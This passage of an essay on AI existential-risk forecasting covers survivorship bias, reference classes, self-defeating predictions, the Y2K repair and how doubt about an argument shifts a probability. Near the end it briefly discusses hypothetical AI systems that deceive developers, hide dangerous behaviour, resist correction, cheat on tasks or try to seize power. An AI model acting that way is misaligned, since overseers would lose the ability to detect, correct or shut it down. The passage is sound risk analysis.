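The critics could narrow their first premise to the claim that every forecast of human extinction has failed. That claim is true, but it would be true no matter how dangerous the past had been, because no one would be alive to look back on a correct forecast.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), on asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, describes the resulting bias with a toy model. Let P be the chance that a certain kind of catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Survivors exist if the catastrophe didn't happen, which has probability 1 − P, or if it happened and spared some people, which has probability P(1 − Q). The chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is therefore

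P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

Dividing the true chance P by this figure gives a measure of how badly the record misleads them, which the paper calls the anthropic overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − PQ) / (1 − Q).

Suppose P is 50% and Q is 90%. Survivors will find a catastrophe in their records only about 9% of the time. This makes η 5.5, so anyone who estimates the risk from the record will get less than a fifth of its true value. If Q is 100%, survivors never find a catastrophe, and the record can't be used to estimate P.

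For famine, Q is practically zero, so η is 1 and there is no bias. In Ehrlich's most optimistic scenario, half a billion of the world's 3.5 billion people starved. The other six-sevenths would have survived to see that he was right. The failure of his forecast is therefore evidence against the reasoning behind it, and the same is true of Malthus's and Crookes's forecasts.

Survivorship also distorts the rewards for forecasting. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) quotes a caveat about Metaculus, a website where people earn points for accurate predictions. Its users can safely predict that humanity will survive, because their points won't matter if everybody dies. A forecaster's good record on questions about extinction is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

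People disagree about how much this bias matters. A long run of survival is more likely if the danger was small, and some philosophers think that survivors may treat it as evidence of that in the ordinary way. Either way, the bias only makes a record of survival less reassuring, and isn't evidence that extinction is likely.

### Russell's three possibilities

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a forecast about nuclear weapons that we can now partly check. The Spectator (1947) reported a talk in which he said that an atomic war would quickly end civilisation, though a few Patagonians might survive, and that only a world government with a monopoly of the major weapons could prevent such a war. He had the main idea within days of Hiroshima. According to the notes in *Civilization and the Bomb, 1944–47*, an edition of his papers, in August 1945 he was arguing for forcing a world government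 and predicting that the United States would not hand its atomic secrets to an international body.

In his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind*, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something "unforeseeable" happened, one of three outcomes would occur by the end of the century: human extinction, a return to barbarism, or a single world government (UnHerd, 2021).

If Russell had listed only extinction, survival to 2000 would have been little evidence against his forecast, because no one could have lived to see it come true. But people could have survived the other two outcomes. If his list had been complete, everyone alive in 2000 would have been living either in barbarism or under a world government. Neither had happened, so the list was incomplete, and survivorship bias can't explain that failure.

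However, survivors cannot tell how likely extinction was. Suppose that in 1950 the true chances were 50% for extinction, 15% each for barbarism and world government, and 20% for some fourth outcome. Half of all possible futures would contain no readers, and the fourth outcome would occur in 40% of the rest (0.2 out of 0.5). Readers would find Russell wrong twice as often as the 20% suggests, and they would be mistaken to conclude that the risk of extinction had been low.

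A false alarm in 1983 gives some reason to think the risk of nuclear war wasn't negligible. A Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. UnHerd lists ten possible reasons why Russell was wrong and calls this one the most disturbing, because it means he was almost right.

Someone in 1950 could have thought of most of the other reasons. They include the fear of mutual destruction, people's habit of muddling through, and the cost of a full nuclear arsenal, which kept most countries from building one. The American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces would now be to avert wars, which is close to what happened. So Russell's case resembles those of Crookes and Ehrlich, where someone had thought of the decisive factor but the forecaster gave it too little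 weight. Russell left room for unforeseeable factors without saying how much.

Russell remained just as certain about what a nuclear war would do. In *The Last Essay*, written in 1967, he thought it "practically certain that the next serious war will exterminate the human race", and said that all competent authorities agreed. If a serious war means one between nuclear powers using their full arsenals, that forecast is still untested. His political forecast failed. He believed that survival required a supreme state, and in a passage reproduced in *Bertrand Russell Quotes* he added that most people would rather risk extermination than accept one. People went on refusing a world government for the rest of the century and survived, which he had not expected.

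### Inventions, successor species and other classes

Even if confident forecasts of doom fail nearly every time, the critics still need their second premise, that AI belongs with the failures. Scott Alexander shows how easily someone can choose a different reference class. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none killed humanity, so the base rate for major inventions is about 0%. But he also says that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

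Laplace's rule makes both numbers slightly less extreme, at 1% for the inventions (1/102) and 93% for the species (13/14), but they are still far apart. Alexander reports that users of LessWrong call this "reference class tennis" and say the only way to win is not to play. His own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 33%, which he doesn't derive from either class.

Each class also has its own faults. The hundred inventions are subject to survivorship bias, since nobody would be left to count an invention that killed everyone, and none of them could form and carry out plans. The dozen species can include ancestors that "disappeared" only because biologists rename a lineage once it has changed enough, not because anything wiped them out. These faults don't cancel out, so they don't justify picking a number between the two classes. Choosing between the classes depends on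 whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or a rival, which is most of the original disagreement.

The critics disagree about which forecasts belong in the reference class. Landau-Taylor counts nuclear doom in its several forms among the failures, whereas Lewis, in CSIS's commentary, exempts it as the one technology with the potential for existential catastrophe, because thousands of warheads on fast missiles could kill hundreds of millions of people. This is a good reason, but it relies on a mechanism rather than the record of failed forecasts. If a plausible mechanism is enough to exempt nuclear war, anyone who wants to keep AI in the class has to show that the mechanism for AI is not plausible.

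One could try to narrow the reference class to dangers that the people closest to a technology take seriously. That would exclude many of the forecasts critics cite. People feared that trains would drive passengers mad and that electric wires would kill them, but it seems no one made a serious case that either would end the human race. When a few outsiders claimed in 2008 that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole and swallow the Earth, physicists were united in rejecting the claim. But some of the people building AI are worried about it themselves. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all run AI companies, have mentioned chances of doom of about 10–25%.

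The narrower class is nearly empty, though. Its clearest other member is the worry among Manhattan Project physicists that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the first test, they calculated that it would not. That calculation settled the question, and a record of past scares would have added nothing.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against the launch in 1986, but NASA dismissed their warnings, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The paper observes that there were no large statistical trials in that case either, and that people who manage risks often have to work with experts' imprecise judgements. This is a persuasive reason to listen to engineers, but it is no better as a base rate than the comparison with Ehrlich, because it is a single case that somebody chose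 knowing how it ended.

### One forecaster's record

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel took a much smaller reference class, Yudkowsky's own earlier predictions, and looked at how they had turned out. Yudkowsky had begun to say that misaligned AI was practically certain to kill everyone, and many people were inclined to defer to him.

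Two of the cases are fairly clear:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet by 2010 at the latest, and thought that deliberate misuse was virtually certain.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Other cases depend more on judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement finding a deep insight and writing an AI that could improve itself. Hanson put more weight on computing power and accumulated knowledge, which is closer to how AI has developed since. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a clear dead end. Garfinkel adds that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50%, based on arguments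 that relied heavily on a very sudden jump in AI ability. Many researchers later stopped finding the case for such a jump compelling.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples, that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better, and that there was about a 50% chance he would end up wanting to correct something. He thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky already had a very high reputation and often drew attention to his own successes. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

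The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments. He argued that pioneers make many bold claims, so "a mixed track record is the price of entry", while cautious people have clean records because they have said little. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but proposed correcting for that while still giving great weight to Yudkowsky's view of which ideas matter. Garfinkel replied that someone can be unusually innovative without having unusually trustworthy probabilities.

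Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave an example of why the probabilities matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would cause human extinction makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000. If the probability is below 50%, the value of that work falls by less than half. A funder choosing between the two causes therefore has to decide whose estimate to use.

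Garfinkel's reference class has an advantage over Landau-Taylor's because it compares similar arguments from the same person, but it is tiny. The two clear failures support discounting Yudkowsky's certainty, though even a fairly harsh discount might leave a substantial probability of catastrophe. Ngo's illustrative discount by a factor of two would turn near-certainty into about 50%. Garfinkel doesn't claim that the record refutes the arguments, and he stresses that many other experts are worried. Those experts' estimates need a separate assessment to the extent that they reached them independently.

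### How far the failures lower the estimate

The induction works better as an argument about how much weight to give a convincing case for doom. In Palladium, Landau-Taylor describes a repeated pattern in which intellectuals establish that some catastrophe is possible in principle, then they or their popularisers slide into saying that it will happen soon, and a large audience is eager to believe them. If persuasive cases for doom often appear when no doom is coming, another one is weak evidence that doom is coming.

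By Bayes' rule, the odds of catastrophe after hearing the argument are the odds before, multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of such a convincing argument if catastrophe were coming, divided by its probability if catastrophe were not coming. Someone who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. If the ratio is 3, the odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Reaching Soares's 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would take a ratio of 171.

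The histories of Ehrlich and Russell make a ratio of 171 hard to believe. Both men were intelligent and well informed, both had considered the ways out, and many capable readers could find nothing wrong with their arguments. False arguments that pass such inspection can't be as rare as that ratio requires. Their failures are therefore a reason to doubt anyone who moves from a low starting probability to near-certainty mainly because the argument seems hard to fault. Experiments on actual AI systems would be separate evidence, with a ratio of their own.

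But someone who starts at 50%, perhaps because the successor species seem the better comparison, needs a ratio of only 9 to reach 90%, and a ratio of 3 would bring them to 75%. The record of failed forecasts does little to show which starting point is right. Despite his scepticism, Landau-Taylor recommends judging each prediction of apocalypse on its technical merits.

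## When the warning itself prevents the disaster

A forecast of disaster can also fail because people believed it and acted. The philosopher Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underrate this possibility. They picture people sleepwalking into a disaster they can see coming, when people often work hard to avoid one once they feel the pressure. He called this mistake *sleepwalk bias*. One of his examples is Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a bloody revolution.

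Schubert suggests two causes: it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it, and people confuse forecasts with warnings. A *warning* is a statement of what will happen unless people act, and a forecast is one of what will happen all things considered. Crookes's address on wheat was a warning, while the opening page of Ehrlich's book was a forecast. Many predictions shift between the two, and a warning will look too gloomy to anyone who reads it as a forecast.

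The confusion may be partly deliberate. People usually assume that somebody will act, so they can easily dismiss a warning about what would happen if nobody did. Unconditional forecasts of disaster are more alarming, and Schubert thinks this may be why people make them.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a high forecast can lower the probability of disaster by frightening people into action, while a low forecast can raise it by reassuring them. Climate scientists may worry that allowing for future climate policies in their forecasts will weaken the concern that produces those policies.

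An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that when experts publish a probability of disaster s, the true probability becomes

f(s) = 0.8 − 0.6s.

If they publish 80%, the true probability falls to 32%. If they publish zero, it is 80%. The only correct forecast is 50%, because publishing it makes the true probability 50%. A reader points out in a comment on the essay that there is always at least one such number if the true probability varies continuously with the published one. There may be none if the response is abrupt. For example, if governments act only on forecasts above 50%, and doing so cuts the risk from 70% to 10%, every forecast will be wrong.

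So people's response only partly excuses a forecast that was far too high, since the forecaster could often have allowed for it. But in the example, the wrong forecast of 80% leaves people safer than the accurate forecast of 50%. Experts who care more about preventing the disaster than about accuracy therefore have a motive to exaggerate, and readers who suspect this will discount their forecasts.

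The essay's solution is to publish conditional forecasts, such as the probability of disaster if nobody responds and the probability if governments regulate strictly. It suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI comes from people assuming different responses without saying so.

### Adams's law of slow-moving disasters

Scott Adams, the *Dilbert* cartoonist, made a much stronger claim than Schubert's. His law of slow-moving disasters, which a commenter quoted under Schubert's post, holds that whenever humanity can see such a disaster coming, "we find a way to avoid it". His examples were Malthus's famine, nuclear war, oil running out and the American national debt. In a blog post quoted in FreedomWorks' *The Future?*, he wrote that human resourcefulness had prevented every kind of global doom that people had predicted, except global warming, which was still in dispute.

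Schubert replied that he had claimed only that sleepwalk bias is one reason to think forecasts of disaster are too pessimistic, and that other considerations might outweigh it. He accepted that people sometimes sleepwalk into disaster.

Adams's law has clear counterexamples. The Newfoundland cod disappeared over years, while fishermen warned about it. Schubert's commenters suggested the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month. They also questioned some of the successes Adams cites. For example, the Soviet Union's peaceful collapse reduced the danger of nuclear war but surprised nearly everyone, so it is hard to count as a disaster that people foresaw and averted.

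After reading the comments, Schubert listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The catastrophe arrives too fast for people to react.
- It is unclear whether it will happen, or hard to observe.
- People can see it, but more immediate concerns win.
- Conflict gets in the way, or each party hopes that others will bear the cost.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

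He guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and dangers that don't. They would then overestimate sleepwalking in most cases and underestimate it in a few.

### The year 2000 bug

The best-documented response to a predicted disaster is probably the repair of the year 2000 bug, or Y2K. Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so a computer could read "00" as 1900. The software engineer Martyn Thomas describes some early failures in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). In 1992 a 104-year-old woman in Minnesota was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as "88". In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants to 31 December 1999 as a test, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving.

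John Koskinen coordinated the American government's response to the Y2K bug. In an interview in the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), he said it had been clear to him two years earlier that "the world as we knew it would end" if nobody did any more work. The New York Stock Exchange would have stayed shut, and banks would have struggled to calculate what they were owed. But the government officially predicted no major failures. Before the date change, President Clinton, with Koskinen beside him, told reporters that he expected "no major national breakdowns", as CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported. Both statements could be true, because Koskinen was describing what would happen without further work, while the government's forecast took that work into account.

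The forecast was right. Thomas lists dozens of failures after midnight, most of them brief but a few serious. In one, a laboratory computer in England miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women, who were wrongly told they didn't need further tests for Down's syndrome.

Koskinen says he disagreed with the doomsayers about whether the repairs could succeed. Many doomsayers were programmers, who knew that big computer projects usually run late and work badly. They expected people to try and fail, which is a different mistake from sleepwalk bias.

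People still dispute whether the repairs were necessary. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin, a sceptic since 1999, argued that most of the money was wasted. Estimates of the worldwide cost range from about $200 billion to $600 billion. Quiggin would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and left most others until they failed. He pointed out that Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999, and that many small firms and schools did nothing, yet they had few problems. Nobody had reported a critical failure during 1999 either, although many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year.

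Quiggin also explained why nobody had much reason to object to the spending. A manager who skipped the repairs would be blamed for any failure, while one who overspent could say that the absence of problems proved the money was well spent. A prevented disaster looks the same afterwards as a false alarm, unless comparable places did not respond to the warning.

Italy is a weaker comparison than it seems. Thomas cites an estimate that Italians spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or about $97 per telephone line, half the American rate. Late starters also benefited from other people's work. Suppliers had corrected products they sold everywhere, and automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies. Koskinen adds that a year of testing had shown that lifts, once a major worry, had no problem, so late starters could ignore them.

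But some of the Y2K danger was never real. The most apocalyptic predictions relied on failures in hard-to-replace "embedded" chips inside machinery. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that projections in late 1998 and early 1999 put the chips' failure rate at 2–3%, while tests later in 1999 suggested 0.001%. The committee still judged the American spending justified, given what people knew at the time, though it found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising".

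Koskinen and Quiggin disagree less than it seems. Koskinen agrees that many small organisations got by with last-minute repairs, and Quiggin agrees that critical systems needed work in advance. Large banks and payroll systems would probably have failed without the repairs, and much of the remaining work could probably have waited. Fixing a system after it fails also relies on human effort, and works when people can still repair the damage.

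### Counting human effort once

The year 2000 computer repairs show why an estimate of risk should include the human response from the start. In 1996, experts expected repair costs to rise as programmers became scarce, and did not foresee how much automated tools would reduce them. But they could foresee that banks would spend heavily to keep their computers running. When human effort is what prevents a disaster, forecasters can often predict that people will make the effort, even if they can't predict what form it will take. Similarly, plant breeders in the Green Revolution were working to raise yields because people were short of food.

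Such effort belongs in the *inside estimate*, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is right as it stands. An estimator who also allows for it in the reserve will count it twice. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 80% if nobody makes a serious effort to prevent it, that a serious effort is 90% likely, and that it would prevent half of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The inside estimate is then

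0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 44%.

If the estimator now remembers that people usually find a way to prevent disaster, and multiplies by 0.55 a second time, the estimate falls another 20 points, to about 24%, without any new evidence.

The calculation has separate numbers for effort and success because effort is much easier to predict. This partly answers Dung's objection to catch-all entries. People can judge from incentives and past behaviour whether governments and companies are likely to try, without knowing what they will invent. Without some idea of the solution, though, it is still hard to judge whether the attempt will work.

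Soares's estimate already includes a view about effort, since most of his conditions for survival are things people would have to do well. Sleepwalk bias is therefore a reason to ask whether he underestimates how likely people are to meet those conditions, rather than an additional factor he forgot.

The embedded chips are a different case. The date didn't affect them, so they had been harmless all along without anyone having to fix them, though most people hadn't known it. An undiscovered limit on what intelligence can achieve would be a similar fact about AI, and if nobody had listed it, it would belong in the reserve.

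### Whether AI leaves room for correction

The forum post *Y2K* presents the repair of the year 2000 bug as a success that humanity should repeat with AI, unlike its response to COVID. Such a repair can work only if people see the danger in time, a fix exists, and they can correct their errors. The bug met all three conditions unusually well. Its date was known, and anyone could preview its effects by turning a computer's clock forward. Programmers knew from the beginning that four-digit years would solve the problem. Most of the mistakes they missed were easy to fix in January.

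AI partly meets the first condition. Many people are aware of the possible danger but disagree about whether it is real, and Schubert names AGI as a possible example of a catastrophe that is hard to observe in advance. The incentives to prevent harm are also weaker. A bank that repaired its computers got much of the benefit itself, while an AI developer that slows down for safety may fall behind its rivals.

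The second condition is more doubtful, because researchers have no agreed method for aligning an AI much more capable than people. Yudkowsky argued in 2026 that careful engineers succeed at unforgiving projects largely by choosing ones they already understand. He wrote that aerospace engineers would refuse a request to use their methods to build a contagious virus that reversed ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how such a virus would work.

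His main argument, about the third condition, was that humanity must get superhuman AI right on the first attempt that could kill everyone, because no one would be left to make a second. He compared this with space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair. NASA had designed the Viking 1 lander on Mars to accept software updates by radio, but in 1982 an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the program that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, including any that would have corrected the mistake. In 1993 NASA lost contact with another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel that had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, which tests on Earth had not reproduced.

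The obvious reply is that people can practise on weaker systems. In answer to an earlier essay by Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had written that we can "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Another researcher, Sam Marks, suggested that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith similarly argued that developers might learn from failures short of extinction, such as catching an AI trying to take over.

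Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach something, but he doubts that the lessons will carry over, because an AI too weak to kill everyone is in a different situation from one that could. He wrote that you can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten, since a thief would wait for the larger sum. Several people who discussed his essay concluded that the disagreement is about how much of what people learn will carry over. Both sides accept that there is a first decisive attempt and that earlier work helps.

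Much depends on which kinds of failure appear early. If dangerous behaviour shows up in systems that people can still switch off, researchers can study it, and public failures may bring in money and regulation as the early date errors did. If it first appears in systems that can hide it or resist correction, waiting for a failure and then fixing it won't work. Some failures may also be survivable however capable the AI is. One commenter argued that a badly aligned AI is an existential danger only if it tries to seize power, and that one that merely cheats on its tasks might not be.

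Having only one attempt does not by itself make success unlikely. As another commenter observed, both sides in a war may have only one chance, and one of them often wins. NASA has landed several probes at the first attempt. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence that mistakes can survive careful testing, but they don't show how likely AI alignment is to fail. They do make the year 2000 bug a poor guide to how often a large effort will succeed. An estimator could reasonably expect governments and companies to work hard on AI safety and still give that work a much lower chance of success than the year 2000 repairs had.

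Schubert thought it would be dangerous to treat sleepwalk bias as a reason to reduce efforts against existential risk, given the stakes and how few people were working on the problem. "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions," he wrote. In the invented example above, experts who reassured the public with a forecast of 20% would leave the true risk at 68%.

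## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

An inside estimate can include everything the estimator has thought of, including human effort, and still rely on a flawed argument. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that allows for this. The paper is about the reverse of the AI case, scientific reports that put the risk of a disaster at almost zero, but the formula holds for any probability.

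Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning is right. Suppose it says one in a billion. A reader who finds the reasoning very solid might give it a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and might think that even then the chance of disaster is only one in 1,000. The reader's overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

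The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it, as its authors admit. But even someone who is 90% sure that the paper is wrong, and that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, ends up with a probability of about one in ten million.

### Theories, models and calculations

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Newton's account of gravity is a theory. A model applies it to a particular asteroid and the Earth, and the calculations turn the model into a probability of impact. An arithmetical slip has nothing to do with whether the theory was right, so they write

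P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

where T and M say that the theory and the model are adequate, and C says that the calculations are correct. They ask for adequacy because Newton's theory is strictly false but good enough for asteroids.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate, based on the planet's heat, that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. They attribute the error to radioactive decay, a then-undiscovered source of heat. Later geophysicists put more of the blame on Kelvin's assumption that heat moves as slowly deep inside the Earth as near the surface, which his former assistant John Perry had challenged in 1895. So Kelvin's case may be closer to those of Crookes and Ehrlich than it looks, since Perry had already identified the factor that mattered most.

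The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory but a bad model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A calculation error caused NASA to lose the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

Slips like that are common. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. Journals retract only about 0.006% of biomedical papers, but based on one statistical model, the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that is a minimum for the share of badly flawed papers, since some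 are never retracted.

These rates are a good reason to distrust a probability of one in a billion. They are much less informative about AI catastrophe, because an argument like Soares's contains hardly any calculation. If it is wrong, the error is probably in its theory of how advanced AI behaves or its model of how governments and companies respond. Ord and colleagues give historical examples of such errors but don't estimate how often they occur.

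### The Large Hadron Collider

Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was about to start up. A few people feared that its collisions would create a black hole, turn the Earth into "strange matter", or make empty space collapse into a lower-energy state. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and the stars with greater energy for billions of years without destroying them.

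For an earlier accelerator in the United States, physicists had used cosmic rays to calculate that the risk from strange matter was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing, which is over a million times the risk they had calculated.

In 2005, when that accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for survivorship bias. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the mistake had not hidden a real danger.

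The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the new collider guarded better against error, by using three arguments in sequence. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and done their damage. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case in which the one before it fails, which reduces the probability that all of them are wrong. Several arguments for AI catastrophe can support one another in the same way, provided they don't share a doubtful premise.

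Ord and colleagues still thought the collider's safety report should not settle the question. They supposed that people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

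A physicist could answer that 0.15% is extremely high. If the safety argument fails, we are back where we were before anyone made it, with no good reason to fear the machine. The paper makes a similar point about dropping a pencil. No one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as dangerous. So the correction to the collider's risk depends mostly on the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, which the paper describes as the hardest part of the formula to estimate.

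### When the reserve lowers a high estimate

In the AI case, P(X | A) is the inside estimate p, and P(not A) is the reserve r. The remaining number, P(X | not A), is the *fallback probability* q: the probability of catastrophe if the argument turns out to be wrong or incomplete. The formula becomes

P(catastrophe) = (1 − r)p + rq = p − r(p − q).

The second version shows that a reserve lowers the estimate only if q is below p. If q equals p, the reserve has no effect, whatever its size.

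The five invented routes to catastrophe, each with a 40% chance, gave an inside estimate of 92%. With a reserve of 20%, the result depends on the fallback probability as follows:

| Fallback probability (q) | Calculation | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.01 | about 74% |
| 50% | 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.50 | about 84% |
| 95% | 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.95 | about 93% |

People who agree on the argument and on the chance that it is wrong can therefore disagree about whether their doubts should lower the estimate. The lowest and highest values of q are close to the base rates that Laplace's rule gave for major inventions (1%) and successor species (93%), so the disagreement about q repeats the earlier one about which class AI belongs to.

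A common-mode defeater would give a fallback probability of zero, and the total would still be 73.6%. With a fallback of 1%, lowering the total from 92% to below 50% would take a reserve of at least 46%, which means treating the argument as almost as likely to be wrong as right.

The same reserve can raise a low estimate. Someone whose inside estimate is 5%, with a 20% reserve and a fallback of 50%, should say 14%. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument nearly always raises an extremely low probability and lowers an extremely high one, because the probability has so little room to move the other way. A 20% reserve could raise an estimate of 92% by at most 1.6 percentage points, but could lower it by as much as 18.4.

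As with human effort, the reserve should cover only what the inside estimate leaves out. An argument can also be wrong and still have a true conclusion. For example, even if Soares is mistaken about misalignment, terrorists could use AI to cause a catastrophe.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander made the same distinction in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), and his answer to one objection suggests a value for q. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, which is the confidence inside the argument. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because more than one time in a billion, a modeller gets confused, a program has a bug, or staff put results under the wrong candidate's name.

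The objection is that a bug is as likely to have made the model's figure too low as too high. Alexander answered that only the model moved us away from our starting probability, which is about 50% for an unknown election, so if the model is broken, we go back towards 50%. He compared relying on a broken model to believing an insane person who reports that an angel announced the same figure. Nobody would accept that person's figure just because the true one might be higher.

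A lottery is different because doubts about how it works don't change the estimate. Bob's chance of winning against a billion other players is about one in a billion even if the lottery might be rigged, because a rigged lottery is no more likely to favour Bob than anyone else. That was our estimate before we considered any argument, so we have no earlier estimate to return to.

On this view, q is whatever probability we had before we heard the argument. This rule makes sense for elections, where people roughly agree on the starting point (although Alexander notes that incumbents in Congress win about 90% of the time). People who disagree about AI mostly don't share a starting point. They may also have evidence that doesn't depend on the argument, such as experiments on AI systems, and q should still reflect that evidence when the argument fails.

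Under Alexander's rule, an argument we trust 99% can also cut the probability of whatever it argues against by a factor of about 100 at most. Some people discussing the collider had put the probability of disaster as low as one in 10²⁵, based on an argument about cosmic rays. But black holes made by cosmic rays might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while the collider's might not, and a probability that low didn't allow for such a gap in the argument.

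For someone predicting catastrophe, the chance of survival can't fall below r(1 − q), where r is the reserve and q is the fallback probability, even if the inside estimate is 100%. To keep the probability of catastrophe above 90%, as Soares does, a person with a fallback probability of 50% must keep the reserve below 20%. With a fallback probability of 1%, the reserve must be below about 10%.

People can use the distinction as an excuse for never being confident about anything. One reader objected that he had once put the probability that Amanda Knox was guilty of murder at 0.001, then let people intimidate him into backing down because the number sounded too confident. He had studied the evidence in detail, and thought that probabilities like 0.1 or 0.3 were for people who had spent a few minutes on it. Alexander doubted that he could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once.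 Italy's highest court cleared Knox in 2015, but one verdict isn't enough to tell whether 0.001 was justified. The reader's complaint is partly fair, because a general worry about overconfidence isn't a reason to distrust one argument more than another.

### Sempere's doubts about AI

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote about his unease with very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, and mentioned meeting someone who put it at 96%. He suggested asking what probability a model gives, whether the model is roughly correct, whether its concepts are robust enough to support chains of inference, whether its unstated assumptions will hold, and what the risk is if the model is wrong. The first question is about p, the middle three are about r, and the last is about q.

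Sempere mostly distrusted the concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed came from a time when researchers pictured advanced AI as an idealised reasoner, or as a much stronger version of Eurisko, an early program that could revise its own rules. He wasn't sure which of the old concerns still applied to deep learning, the method behind today's systems. He accepted that an arbitrarily intelligent AI would be dangerous, but didn't think he could infer much from this about the systems of the next few decades.

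He illustrated the problem with the case for taxing land, which many people find convincing. The supply of land is fixed, so a tax on its value shouldn't discourage anyone from producing it or distort other decisions. But somebody has to measure the value of the land, and the tax might cause harm at that step. Every step of such an argument can look valid even though one of its concepts doesn't quite fit the world.

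His other main worry was that the case for AI risk can seem stronger in debate than it is. A small, intelligent community has spent years making that case, while people who find it unconvincing usually go and work on something else.

A commenter who thinks the risk is extremely high replied that the field is old enough for people to have looked hard for factors that would raise or lower it. He also thought deep learning had *raised* the risk, because its developers have so little control over what happens inside their systems. This second point concerns the fallback probability, since someone can agree that the old theory of AI was wrong and still believe the danger is greater than it implied.

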